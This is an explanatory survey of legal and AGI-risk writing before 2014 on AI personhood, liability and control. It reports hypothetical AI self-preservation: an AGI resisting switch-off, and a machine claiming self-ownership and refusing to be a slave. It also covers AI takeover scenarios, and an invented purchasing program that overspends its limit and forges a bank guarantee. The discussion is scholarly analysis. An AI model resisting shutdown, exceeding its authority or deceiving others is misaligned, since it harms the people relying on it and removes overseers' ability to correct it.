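# Legal scholarship on regulating advanced AI before 2014

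## What lawyers and AI writers were asking before 2014

Before 2014, legal scholars wrote a small number of articles, books and conference papers about machines that might one day act and decide without a person directing each step. They asked whether such a machine could hold rights, who should pay when it hurts someone, and whether a government could or should control the research that leads to it. Over the same years, a separate group of writers, many linked to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, argued that AI with general, human-level ability could cause a global catastrophe. They also raised some legal questions, but the two groups seldom responded to each other.

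The legal literature was thin, as its own contributors noted. In a footnote to *Accelerating AI*, John McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, remarked that the subject had "not bulked large in legal scholarship" and named one earlier article, from 1992. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the attorney Matthew Scherer (2016) still found a "dearth" of legal work on ways to regulate AI, though he thought the related scholarship on robots was somewhat better developed.

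### The legal tools

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as having its own rights and duties. Humans are the obvious example, but corporations are legal persons too. A bakery company can own its oven, sign a lease and defend a lawsuit, and if it loses, it pays the judgment with its own money. The company has no body or mind, so legal personhood cannot require either. Lawmakers can also grant some rights without others, so the company may own land but not vote.

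Agency is the law of acting for someone else. A shop assistant who sells a coat makes a contract between the customer and the shop's owner, even if the owner never hears of the sale. The assistant is the legal agent and the owner is the principal. Software that buys things for its user seems to do a similar job, but legal scholars disagreed over whether something that is not a legal person can be a legal agent.

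Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who reads a message at the wheel and hits a cyclist is negligent. The cyclist normally has to show that the carelessness caused the injury and that this kind of injury was foreseeable. The second requirement is hard to apply to a machine whose designers could not predict what it would do.

Products liability law can hold makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective goods. If a toaster with bad wiring sets fire to a kitchen, the owner can often recover damages from the manufacturer by proving the defect, without proving that anyone at the factory was careless. Lawyers call this "strict" liability.

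Negligence and products liability belong to tort law, the part of private law that deals with compensation for wrongs, and they apply after the damage is done. Advance licensing requires approval beforehand, as when a drug company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed the trials and approved it. Scherer gave four reasons why AI research is a poor fit for advance licensing. The work can be discreet, because it needs little physical infrastructure, and discrete, because separate teams may build the parts without coordinating. It can also be diffuse, with contributors scattered across countries, and opaque, because an outsider may be unable to detect a harmful feature by inspecting the system.

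Under postal treaties, governments agree to carry one another's mail. These treaties are easy to keep because every member benefits and failures are obvious. Treaties that limit weapons or research need a way to catch states that cheat, and they do not bind states that never joined.

### AGI, self-improvement and friendly AI

The best single guide to the vocabulary of the AGI-risk writers is *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey by Kaj Sotala, a former researcher at the institute, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. It first appeared as a technical report (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013). The definitions here come from the journal version (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015).

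Narrow AI matches people in particular domains, such as chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform at or above the human level across many domains, including ones new to it. Sotala and Yampolskiy concede that the real boundary may be less clear. McGinnis used "strong AI" to mean much the same thing as AGI, namely machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving.

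The idea of rapid self-improvement goes back at least to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. In this scenario, people build a machine slightly better than they are at designing machines. It designs a still better designer, and the cycle repeats until machines far surpass human ability. AGI-risk writers call this an intelligence explosion. Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguish it from two other routes to sudden change. In a "hardware overhang", the software for AGI is developed only after there are enough cheap computers to run thousands or millions of copies. In a "speed explosion", machines design faster chips and run on them, which lets them finish the next generation sooner.

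Any of these processes is a "hard takeoff" if it gives an AGI effective control of the world within a few years. Earlier authors had used the term only for processes that took months. Sotala and Yampolskiy extended it because even a few years might be too short for society to react. That is a reasonable concern about legislation and a stronger one about treaties. In a soft takeoff, people have enough time to correct mistakes.

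Sotala and Yampolskiy base their warning that a slow start might mislead on a small calculation. If machines do their share of AI research in almost no time, the remaining human share, *h*, sets the pace. Research then runs 1/*h* times as fast as it did when people did everything, which is twice as fast when *h* is one half and a hundred times as fast when *h* is one hundredth. Moving from a half to a hundredth therefore multiplies the speed by fifty (they print ninety-nine, apparently a slip). An observer who had seen only the first doubling would have little reason to expect the fiftyfold increase that followed.

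Many people who took AI seriously rejected some part of this. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that nobody had a good example of an algorithm that could be improved without limit. The economist Robin Hanson thought AGI might make the economy double in months, but he still regarded the change as mainly an economic transition comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

An AGI that is merely indifferent to people might still harm them, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and continued existence. It might take what people need or resist being switched off. The Singularity Institute called its remedy "Friendly AI", meaning advanced AI designed to benefit humans and not to harm them. In McGinnis's summary of the institute's goals, such an AI would seek to eliminate "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". McGinnis proposed a much weaker standard,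 that AI should not harm humans or limit their freedom through malevolence or stupidity. This is closer to the duties to avoid harm that courts routinely enforce.

### Bill Joy and relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. Joy worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics might copy themselves, so that one release or one mistake could spread. He contrasted these technologies with nuclear weapons, which had stayed in the hands of governments because they were expensive and needed scarce materials, whereas a small group might be able to engineer a germ. He also expected robots to become more intelligent than people, and doubted that people could then control them.

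He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up research that could lead to the dangerous technologies. Scientists and engineers would help by swearing an oath, similar to the Hippocratic oath, not to do such work. The essay mattered to lawyers because, as McGinnis observed, anyone who wants relinquishment has to turn it into specific legal prohibitions.

Replies to Joy came quickly and offered several alternatives to banning the technologies or ignoring them. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy that the technologies were feasible and dangerous, but disagreed about how much to give up. He argued that abandoning a whole field would drive it underground, leave it to the least responsible people, and deprive the sick of treatments. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline that nanotechnologists forgo devices able to replicate in a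 natural environment. He also wanted regulators and police surveillance. For reassurance, he pointed to computer viruses, estimating their damage at well under a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. He gave no source for the figure and admitted that viruses are seldom lethal, though he thought a deadlier threat would provoke a far more intense response.

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, argued that Joy considered only technology and ignored the forces that redirect it, including governments and courts. Forecasters in the 1950s had promised a small nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties almost stopped the growth of nuclear power. In 2000, consumer boycotts were doing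 something similar to genetically modified food. Brown and Duguid also called worries about robots premature, since the robots of the time could not learn in any significant way. Their point about institutions holds even if they were wrong about robots, but it is incomplete. They did not explain which rules a court or an agency would apply, and regulators can find nuclear plants much more easily than software.

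In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the futurist Max More (2000) called relinquishment unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring the people who had already thought about these technologies. The same complaint could be made about much of the later writing.

### Status, liability and control

Three questions run through this literature, and they are easy to confuse.

- **Status:** is the machine a legal person, a legal agent, or just property?
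- **Liability:** who pays when it causes harm?
- **Control:** should anyone restrict, supervise or subsidise its development?

An answer to one of these questions rarely settles another. Courts can hold someone liable for a dog bite although the dog is not a legal person, while a company is a legal person and is liable for its own debts. A medicine needs a licence before sale, but its maker may still owe compensation if it harms someone. A government could ban a line of AI research without deciding whether the resulting machine would have rights.

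The questions are connected, which is partly why writers conflated them. Scherer listed tort liability with licensing and research oversight as a traditional method of regulation. This is reasonable, because a manufacturer who expects to pay for accidents has a motive to prevent them. The motive weakens as the possible harm grows beyond the manufacturer's assets, and it disappears in the case that most concerned AGI-risk writers, where no claimant or court would be left. Scherer warned that rules applied after harm occurs might fail against a catastrophic risk.

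According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Hanson proposed using legal status to control AGIs, through a legal framework that both humans and AGIs would have an interest in upholding. AGIs would then respect human property much as working people let the retired keep their savings. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that this mutual advantage would last. They cited the economic historian Gregory Clark's example of Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924 because the other horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. They concluded that property rights would protect people only if somebody could enforce them against AGIs, and that the enforcers would have to include AGIs that were already safe. On that argument, legal status cannot replace the technical work of making AGIs safe, though it might still be useful once that work is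 done.

### Who wrote, and where

Legal scholars published mainly in law reviews, the academic journals of law schools. McGinnis's essay, for example, appeared in the *Colloquy* of the *Northwestern University Law Review*. Robot law, the scholarship on robots and autonomous machines, gained its own annual conference, We Robot, in 2012. The field's natural subjects were machines already on sale or nearly so.

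AGI-risk writers published their work in institute reports, edited volumes and online forums. The 2013 survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* is typical. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known until that year as the Singularity Institute, published it because, at 60 pages, it was too long for a journal. The survey had more than 250 references, and many members of the forum Less Wrong had commented on drafts, according to the forum's discussion page for it. It later appeared in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal that law professors were unlikely to consult.

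A third community, "machine ethics", worked on giving moral rules to current systems. Sotala and Yampolskiy left out most of its papers as too concerned with narrow AI.

The main works and events, in order:

- **1992:** Lawrence Solum's article "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences".
- **2000:** Joy's essay in *Wired*.
- **2001:** *Creating Friendly AI*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute.
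- **2004:** the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's book on catastrophic risks.
- **2008:** Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*.
- **2010:** McGinnis's essay, and Gabriel Hallevy's article on crimes by AI robots.
- **2010 and 2011:** other legal proposals on the capacity and agency of machines.
- **2012:** the first We Robot conference.
- **2013:** Grant Wilson's proposal for a treaty on dangerous technologies, and the survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy.

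### What AI could do in 2010 to 2013

In 2010 McGinnis argued that strong AI was plausible. He pointed to computers that had beaten the best chess players since 1997 and to cars that could drive themselves through city traffic, citing a 2007 race run by DARPA, the American military research agency. He also cited the growth in the armed forces' Predator drones from ten in 2001 to 180 at the end of 2007, although human pilots flew these remotely. On 6 May 2010 automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" on the American stock market, where software did damage before its supervisors could react. Other programs searched legal documents for relevant material or handled customer service. All of this was narrow AI, and a system built for one task often needed major changes or a complete redesign to do another.

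Hardware looked closer to matching the human brain than software did. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite estimates of the brain's computing capacity of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 reached 10¹⁶ floating-point operations per second. They caution that the units do not convert reliably. No one had software with the brain's general ability to learn. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported overall scepticism about AGI risk but supported more research on it.

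Anyone writing about AI regulation before 2014 had hardly any AI-specific law to study and had to reason from older law and imagined cases. Even in 2016, Scherer found little legislation specific to AI beyond a few states' statutes on autonomous vehicles and drones, and virtually no courts that had decided who is liable for harm caused by an AI.

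## Solum's test cases for AI legal personhood (1992)

In *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence* (1981), Sam Lehman-Wilzig of Bar-Ilan University in Israel asked which existing rules might fit a machine that did harm. He published the article in *Futures*, a forecasting journal, and was especially interested in crimes by humanoid robots. He sorted harmful machine behaviour into four kinds, using examples from engineering research and science fiction, and then searched older law for principles to build on.

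Lehman-Wilzig justified starting so early with a list of what machines could do. According to the list, engineers had already built, or proved possible, machines that learned from their mistakes, showed curiosity, recognised their own kind, repaired themselves indefinitely and reproduced in five different ways. The list mixes working devices with proofs on paper, so it is a poor guide to the machines of 1981. He also cited John Kemeny's conclusion that machines pass six tests for living matter, though one of the six is a "natural" composition, which a manufactured machine would seem to lack by definition. The legal argument did not need any of this, since a company is a legal person without being alive. McNally and Inayatullah (1988) quoted Lehman-Wilzig's list at length in *The rights of robots. Technology, culture and law in the 21st century*. Their research for the Hawaii courts was mostly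 on the short and medium term, but the long-term question of robot rights fascinated them, and they thought there was a strong possibility that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years.

He defended his use of fiction by arguing that people cannot tell in advance what is impossible from what is merely unlikely. Bertolini (2016), in *Robots as Products*, objected that mixing fiction with existing or foreseeable technology stirs up fears that could hold back useful tools, and leads to rules that ignore the differences between applications. This is a good reason to keep fiction out of laws on products such as robot vacuum cleaners, but it is a weaker objection to using fiction to think about a danger before the machine exists.

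### From product to person

The 1981 article started with products liability and moved on to legal categories that treat the machine as having progressively more of a mind. Under products liability, someone injured by a robot sues the manufacturer and has to prove a defect, as with a badly wired toaster. This works less well for a robot that learns after the sale than for one that does what its makers designed it to do, because a court may find no defect in the robot as it left the factory.

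In a later talk, Lehman-Wilzig (2007) explained three of the higher categories. Ancient Jewish law required much closer supervision of a goring ox than of a docile sheep. He took this to mean that the law treated animals as having consciousness but not volition, the ability to choose how to behave. Owners could keep watch over dangerous animals because people knew beforehand which ones they were, but this reasoning would no longer fit an AI that chose its own conduct.

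Slaves were property, but the law recognised that they made choices. In his summary, Jewish law did not hold masters liable for injuries their slaves caused, because slaves understood the consequences of their actions. Roman law followed the same principle for crimes but not for civil claims. He argued that the law could likewise treat a machine as having a mind, even if the machine started out as property. A robot with no money cannot pay damages, so anyone it injures needs something like the Roman rule for civil claims, under which the owner still pays.

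The third category was diminished capacity. English common law took some rights away from adults with mental disabilities or illnesses, permanently or temporarily, but still prohibited killing or maiming them. Lehman-Wilzig thought society might one day regard an AI as fully human and still give it fewer rights, if there was an objective reason to do so.

Each step up shifts more responsibility from the maker or owner to the machine and requires the court to know more about the machine's mind. Lehman-Wilzig conceded that volition is a "very tricky concept" even for people, whose behaviour owes much to instinct, reflex and upbringing.

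Lawyers are still choosing among these categories. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) compared products, animals, slaves, electronic persons and agents, and preferred agents because employers are already liable for what their employees do at work. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), a brief from the Institute for Family Studies, asked whether AI is more like a tool or an animal and concluded that "tool" was easier to defend. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), which Tsalidis wrote for the Future of Life Institute, argued for ordinary product liability.

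### An AI as trustee

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Lawrence Solum (1992), then a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, imagined two lawsuits and worked out what each side would argue, rather than looking for the category that AI most resembles. He did not mention Lehman-Wilzig. As far as he knew, the first legal thinker to raise the question of AI personhood was Christopher Stone, in a footnote about computers in a 1972 article on whether trees should be able to sue.

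Solum began with the legal philosopher John Chipman Gray, who knew that legal systems had given rights to Roman temples and found ships "guilty", but thought it a fiction to call something a person if it had no intelligence or will. Solum built one lawsuit around each of these two qualities. The trustee case is about intelligence, meaning the ability to do a complicated job, and the constitutional case is about will.

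In a trust, one person holds property for the benefit of another. Suppose a woman leaves $500,000 in shares in trust. Her son Daniel gets the income for as long as he lives, and her granddaughter Ruth gets the shares when he dies. The woman is the settlor, Daniel and Ruth are the beneficiaries, and whoever holds and manages the shares is the trustee.

Solum described three stages by which a program might take over the trustee's work.

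1. The program buys and sells shares, sends Daniel his payments, follows the instructions if a beneficiary dies and files the tax return. A human trustee makes the final investment decisions and checks that the program has kept to the terms of the trust.
2. Programs become better investors than people, and settlors start instructing trustees to follow the program's advice. The human signs papers and collects a fee, and can now look after thousands or even tens of thousands of trusts. She still steps in when somebody sues, until the program learns to send those cases to her lawyers as well.
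3. A settlor leaves the human out altogether. This saves the fee, and human trustees sometimes embezzle the money or overrule the program and lose it.

The second stage was plausible. Freitas (1985), in *The Legal Rights of Robots*, had described cases in which courts faulted pilots for not using the autopilot or for overriding it. Trustees have a duty not to delegate their job, but Solum thought this would rarely be an obstacle. A settlor can waive the duty, and courts had come to ask whether a particular kind of delegation was normal business practice. Delegation to programs would therefore become more acceptable as trustees relied on them more.

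No legal rule covers the third stage. The standard summary of American trust law allowed human beings, governments and corporations to be trustees, so a trustee did not have to be human. But human beings make decisions for governments and corporations, and none would do so for the AI.

### Could it be held responsible?

A trustee who manages the money carelessly has to repay the loss, but the program has no money of its own. Solum answered that it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee could. If it can pay for the harm it causes by carelessness, then for practical purposes it can bear the duty.

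Some invented figures illustrate this. A human trustee charges Daniel's trust 1 per cent a year, or $5,000, including her insurance. The program costs $500 a year to run. Each year there is a 1 in 200 chance that it makes a serious mistake, such as a bug that makes it buy and sell the same shares repeatedly and lose $100,000 in brokers' fees. (If the shares lose $100,000 because the whole market falls, nobody has breached a duty or owes anything.) Mistakes therefore cost an average of $500 a year, and an insurer that adds 50 per cent for expenses and profit charges $750. With insurance, the program costs $1,250 a year, which saves the trust $3,750.

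The answer holds up for a single trust, but the attraction of the program is that it can run thousands, and this changes the insurance. Take 10,000 trusts like Daniel's, worth $5 billion in total and paying $7.5 million a year in premiums. If each has its own human trustee with a 1 in 200 chance of a serious mistake, the insurer can expect about 50 claims a year, costing $5 million, which the premiums cover. If one program runs all the trusts, they all share the same bug. Most years bring no claims, and then one year brings 10,000 at once, for $1 billion, which would take 133 years of premiums to cover.

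The average loss is the same in both cases, but a sensible insurer would charge far more or limit its payout if the trusts shared a fault. With a limit of $50 million, each trust would get back $5,000 of its $100,000. A long clean record would not reassure the insurer much, since, as Solum pointed out, years without a bug do not show that there isn't one. He considered insurance for a single trustee and did not discuss faults shared by many trusts.

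Insurance also may not cover deliberate wrongdoing. If the program quietly moved all $500,000 to another account, the insurer could refuse to pay, and nobody can send a program to prison. Solum therefore considered the reasons for punishing trustees. One is deterrence, but this program cannot steal, so there is nothing to deter. If anything, he thought, that made it a better trustee. Another is that wrongdoers deserve punishment, which seems to make no sense for software. A third is that punishment teaches everyone else that the job is serious, but it is hard to see what people would learn from watching someone switch off a program. He admitted that the last two reasons raise difficulties he could not resolve, though he noted that the law punishes corporations despite similar doubts.

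Solum's reply about deterrence works only if the program cannot steal, which he stipulated. In a footnote, he allowed that a sufficiently intelligent AI might commit crimes on its own initiative. It might, for example, discover that it could get inside information from other AIs and break the securities laws. His answer to the next objection requires this more intelligent kind of AI, which weakens his reply about deterrence.

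### Could it use judgment?

Trustees sometimes have to do things that the settlor never thought of. Solum borrowed an example in which a settlor tells the trustee to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government, which become worthless after a revolution. A court would tell a human trustee to stop buying them. A program serving as trustee might keep buying them because their price had fallen.

One way around this is to write broader instructions, such as "any major stock exchange" rather than "the New York Stock Exchange", but nobody can foresee everything. Another is to specify that a human takes over when something unexpected happens, but the program then has to detect the unexpected event. The only complete solution is a program that can cope with new situations as people do. This would require solving what researchers called the frame problem, roughly how to get a machine to work out which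 facts matter when its circumstances change. Solum did not expect them to solve it soon.

Fairness is also a difficulty. Suppose Daniel needs $40,000 for an operation, and the only way to raise it is to sell shares that would otherwise go to Ruth. The trustee has to be impartial between them, but no formula determines what impartiality requires here. The settlor could forbid all such requests in advance, but the trust would then serve its purpose less well.

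If Daniel sues, the trustee has to decide whether to settle and whether its own lawyers are running up the bill. Solum warned against idealising human trustees, who often get these decisions wrong. He suggested that a human could take over during the case, or that a court could appoint someone to act for the program. He also suggested that the trust could end when anyone sued, but admitted that the beneficiaries could then never enforce their rights.

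Solum concluded that an AI trustee would have to be able to handle new situations, treat people fairly and make decisions in a lawsuit. The law had no separate class of trustees for simple trusts, so anyone allowed to run a simple trust was also allowed to run a complicated one. An AI could meet these requirements without passing the Turing test, since a trustee does not need to talk convincingly about subjects such as baseball. In that test, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Legislators could create a limited kind of trustee for simple trusts, but Solum thought they should not do so if the AI would be unable to make the decisions needed when somebody sued.

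Solum thought that a human standing by to take over from an AI would not be the real trustee. Suppose the woman had chosen a friend as trustee, and they had agreed that a lawyer would replace the friend if anything went badly wrong. If nothing did, no one would say afterwards that the lawyer had been the trustee all along. Solum seems right about who counts as the trustee, but that doesn't settle who can pay Daniel back, which he is likely to care about more.

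### An AI claims constitutional rights

The other lawsuit takes place much further in the future. AIs drive cars, manage factories, invent things and write best-selling romance novels, and people deal with them every day. One of them sues, claiming that nobody may own it because the Thirteenth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution abolished slavery.

Solum first set aside the easy arguments for giving AIs rights, which were based on human interests. For example, people might benefit from what AIs had to say, and that could be a reason to give AIs freedom of speech. He wanted to know whether an AI should have rights for its own sake. The distinction is still useful, because Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, found that arguments for AI personality usually appeal to its practical usefulness and compare AIs with corporations. Solum did not think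 the comparison helped with this second lawsuit, because a corporation's rights may simply be a way of protecting its shareholders.

**The AI is not human.** If this objection is about the meaning of the word "person", the reply is that the meaning could change once people had lived and worked with AIs for years. Someone might instead argue that only humans matter morally, or that giving AIs rights is not in humans' interest. Solum compared these arguments to slave owners' reasons for denying rights to slaves, but admitted that the comparison does not answer them, since someone who thinks morality covers only humans already thinks the two cases are different. He left this objection unanswered, and it may be the hardest one to overcome.

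**The AI lacks something that persons have.** This is six objections with the same form. Each is the claim that persons must have some quality, that no machine can have it, and that a machine that seems to have it is only simulating it.

The first candidate is a soul. Solum replied that courts in a society with many religions should give reasons that citizens of any religion could accept, and that claims about souls do not qualify. This is a convincing argument for keeping such claims out of legal briefs, at least when other reasons can settle the case. In a footnote, he acknowledged the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt's rival view that people may rely on religious reasons when shared reasons cannot settle a question. The rest of Solum's discussion suggests that shared reasons might not be enough to settle this one.

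Solum gave a similar reply about interests, arguing that a court should not decide what makes a life good when citizens disagree so deeply about it. Some people think a good life consists of good meals, sport and raising children, none of which an AI could enjoy. Others would count knowledge, play and friendship, which it perhaps could. This reply answers an objection but does not show that an AI has interests. To have rights for its own sake, an AI must have a life that can go well or badly for it, and whether it does depends mainly on whether it is conscious.

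Solum said he did not know whether an AI could be conscious. He imagined an AI testifying in court that it is aware. The owner's lawyer argues that it is a "zombie", which behaves as if it were conscious but feels nothing. The AI's lawyer answers that you can't directly observe your neighbour's consciousness either, yet you don't conclude that she is a zombie. Solum thought the court should begin with a presumption against the AI, because as far as anyone knew, only brains had produced consciousness. Behaviour that only conscious beings had shown before would count as evidence in the AI's favour.

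The comparison with the neighbour is of limited help, because your neighbour has a brain like yours and learned to talk about pain by being in pain, while a program that imitates human writing would talk about pain whether or not it ever felt any. Solum partly saw this problem. He noted that it would be easy to write a program that demanded its freedom, and he accepted that science might one day show that a particular AI had only the outward signs of consciousness. He therefore concluded that good evidence combines the right behaviour with underlying processes similar enough to those in human minds, which is much more persuasive than the courtroom speech.

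The philosopher John Searle had argued that computers lack "intentionality", the property of being about something, as thoughts and words are. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to send out when other characters come in. People outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man is only matching shapes, which Searle thought was all any program does. Solum predicted that jurors would have little patience with this argument if everyone already said that the car "knows all the good shortcuts". He may well be right about jurors, but their reaction would not show that Searle was wrong.

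Solum's answer on feelings was similar. A computer might have emotions if they are something the brain computes, but might not if they depend on hormones and the rest of human chemistry. He left this question to scientists. He also doubted that persons need emotions, and said he would want to treat Mr Spock from *Star Trek* as a person even if Spock had none.

Solum's argument about free will was stronger. He argued that physical causes determine what people do as well as what computers do, and that if a free action is one that results from conscious reasoning and deliberation, an AI could act freely. An AI whose owner could force it to obey by remote control would have lost something important, as would a person with a similar device in her brain, but neither case shows that AIs or people in general are not free.

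One objection Solum considered is that an AI is property because somebody made it. John Locke argued that people own what they make with their labour, and people make AIs. But parents make children and do not own them. Locke's explanation was that God makes children, which a modern court could not rely on. Solum asked the reader to imagine scientists who build an ordinary human being from raw chemicals. Nobody would think that this person was born a slave. Being made by someone therefore does not settle whether a thing is property, and the court has to ask first whether the AI is a person. This is probably the most successful reply in the article. Solum left one problem open in a footnote. If companies will build AIs only when they can own them, refusing to allow ownership might mean that the AIs never exist. Solum wondered whether people might have a duty not to bring them into the world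 as slaves.

### What the law adds to the philosophy

Solum mainly wanted to make progress on whether artificial intelligence is possible, rather than to advise judges. He thought imaginary lawsuits were a good way to do this because a lawsuit forces people to say what difference their answer would make. Nothing depends on who wins Turing's test, and he thought this had encouraged philosophers to invent stranger and stranger examples.

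Searle's Chinese room argument matters differently in the two lawsuits. Even if Searle is right, it makes no difference to Daniel, who needs a trustee that pays him on time and invests sensibly. It could matter a great deal to the AI seeking its freedom. Two people arguing about whether machines can "think" may therefore be arguing about different things, which is useful to know whichever of them is right.

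His other, more ambitious reason was that he saw law as a store of practical judgments that people had written down, applied to many cases and argued about in public. Checking an intuition about machines against how the law treats corporations, infants and the insane can show that the intuition proves too much. For instance, someone who thinks AIs cannot have rights because they cannot have duties has to explain why infants have rights. Solum also warned that a long-standing rule can still be wrong.

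The method is better for finding out what people would do than for finding out what is true. Jurors who grew up with friendly machines might believe the machines were conscious, and jurors who had not might refuse to, so their verdicts would be evidence of their own attitudes rather than of machine consciousness. Solum thought the question could not be answered until AI was part of everyday life, and that judges should then avoid grand theories. Later legal writers took up parts of the problem he had left open. For example, Hubbard wrote about the capacities a legal person needs, and Chopra and White wrote about software as an agent. *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024) also predicted that judges would have to work through the problem, and called legal personhood a "flexible and political concept".

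### Harm to a whole society

Each lawsuit involves one machine and a few people. At worst, the beneficiaries in the trustee case lose their money, and someone in the constitutional case keeps a person as property. The article also raised the much worse possibility that AIs might turn out to be smarter than people and practically immortal, and might take over if they had legal rights. Solum called this the "paranoid anthropocentric" argument, mentioned the second *Terminator* film, and dealt with it in a few sentences. He wrote that the danger seemed remote and that, even if it was real, it was no argument against legal personhood, because the solution would be "not to create them in the first place".

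This is partly right, since denying a dangerous machine the right to own property will not stop it from doing damage if it has no reason to respect the law. But legal status also affects the danger. A program that is trustee for 10,000 trusts lawfully controls $5 billion. An AI that wins its Thirteenth Amendment case no longer has an owner with the right to alter it or switch it off. Someone worried about an AI takeover would want to consider both effects before giving AIs rights.

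Liability and insurance do not fill the gap. The insurer in the example could not pay for even the $1 billion bug, which caused only financial harm. A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes also has less reason to prevent it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) discussed this "judgment-proof problem" as a particular risk if AI develops in ways its designers did not intend.

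Choosing "not to create them" is also a policy, but Solum did not say how anyone would carry it out. Someone would have to decide, and on what evidence, which research was too dangerous, and what to do about researchers in other countries who continued. Solum cited people who thought the question might become urgent. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, and Ray Kurzweil thought a machine would pass Turing's test between 2020 and 2070. Solum said he did not know enough to make even an educated guess of his own, and he did not ask what a government should do in the meantime.

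## Capacity, agency and crime: proposals of 2010 and 2011

Solum expected judges to wait until people lived alongside AIs before deciding what AIs were. In 2010 and 2011 other writers proposed rules that courts could, at least in principle, apply sooner. F. Patrick Hubbard, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, proposed a test for when a machine should stop being property. Samir Chopra, a philosopher, and Laurence White, a lawyer, argued that courts could treat software as a legal agent without waiting for it to resemble a person. Gabriel Hallevy, of Ono Academic College in Israel, argued that the ordinary definitions of crime already covered robots.

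An invented case makes the proposals easier to compare. Anna owns a coffee roastery and lets a program buy her beans. She instructs it to spend at most $20,000 per order. For two years the program buys from a supplier, Bruno, who knows nothing about the limit. Twice it goes over by $2,000, and Anna lets the orders stand. One night it finds a frost forecast, predicts that prices will rise, and orders $80,000 of beans on credit. Bruno's office asks for proof that Anna can pay, and the program makes up a bank guarantee and sends it. The frost never comes. The beans are soon worth $56,000, and Anna wants to cancel the order.

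### Hubbard's capacity test

*Do Androids Dream?* (Hubbard 2011) began with a university computer system that announces it is now a person. It refuses to be a slave and offers 70 per cent of its computing capacity in exchange for power and upkeep. Hubbard distinguished the machine's claim to have a person's capacities, which he treated as a question of fact, from its claim to a right to own itself, which is a matter of law and politics.

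Hubbard proposed to judge the capacities by behaviour alone. The machine must be able to interact with its surroundings, learn from them, and think and communicate in complex ways. An ordinary adult's level of ability is enough. The machine probably doesn't need a body, since Hubbard allowed that something might "live" entirely as data.

Hubbard also required a machine to have a sense of itself as lasting over time and a plan for its life that it cares about. A thermostat has a goal, but it does not care whether the room warms up. For Hubbard, caring meant at least wanting to survive and having some purpose beyond survival. That purpose could be peculiar, as in an example he borrowed from the political philosopher John Rawls, of a man who solves mathematical problems for a living and whose great pleasure is counting blades of grass. A machine with the same pleasure would qualify. Hubbard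 did not require emotions such as grief or jealousy. He thought it arbitrary to demand them only because humans have them, and he saw an ethical problem in building machines that suffer.

The last requirement is an ability to live in a community with other persons. Rawls had described communities whose members share a whole outlook on life, and others whose members disagree about religion but accept fair terms of cooperation. He also described a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that each side keeps only because breaking it would not benefit that side. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century tolerated each other on this basis. Hubbard required only a modus vivendi. The machine has to understand what humans want from the bargain, but it does not have to care about them and can simulate sympathy.

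Hubbard had several reasons for setting the standard this low. People might refuse to believe that a machine had a sense of justice, however good the evidence. Countries already deal with each other out of self-interest. A machine might also need people to treat it as a person before it could develop a sense of fairness, as children do. Hubbard thought that people might eventually come to believe machines had feelings, and might even be right, but he questioned whether being right would matter.

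Anna's program does not pass. It communicates well enough to trade, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that it minds whether the roastery succeeds or whether Anna deletes it. It also responded to Bruno's request for security by forging a document, which is poor evidence that it can keep a bargain. The program therefore remains Anna's property, and Bruno has to rely on ordinary law. (Hubbard took up the ordinary law of robot injuries in a later paper for We Robot.)

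A corporation, although it is a legal person, would also fail Hubbard's test, because people do its thinking. The test is about which artificial things should own themselves, and a legislature could let a machine hold a bank account without applying the test.

An obvious objection is that someone could build a machine to talk convincingly about its life plan. Hubbard admitted that his test was vague and that human bias might affect the results, but he replied that courts already decide hard cases about people, such as whether to commit someone to a hospital, without a settled theory of the mind. That reply addresses vagueness better than imitation. A company might design a machine to pass Hubbard's test, especially if passing would free the company from responsibility for what the machine did, and courts don't face this problem when they assess a patient's competence.

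### What follows from passing

A machine that passes has a *prima facie* right to own itself, meaning that it should get the right unless there is a very good independent reason to refuse. Hubbard considered the possible reasons, including that slaves are useful. He dismissed that one because people had used the same argument for enslaving humans.

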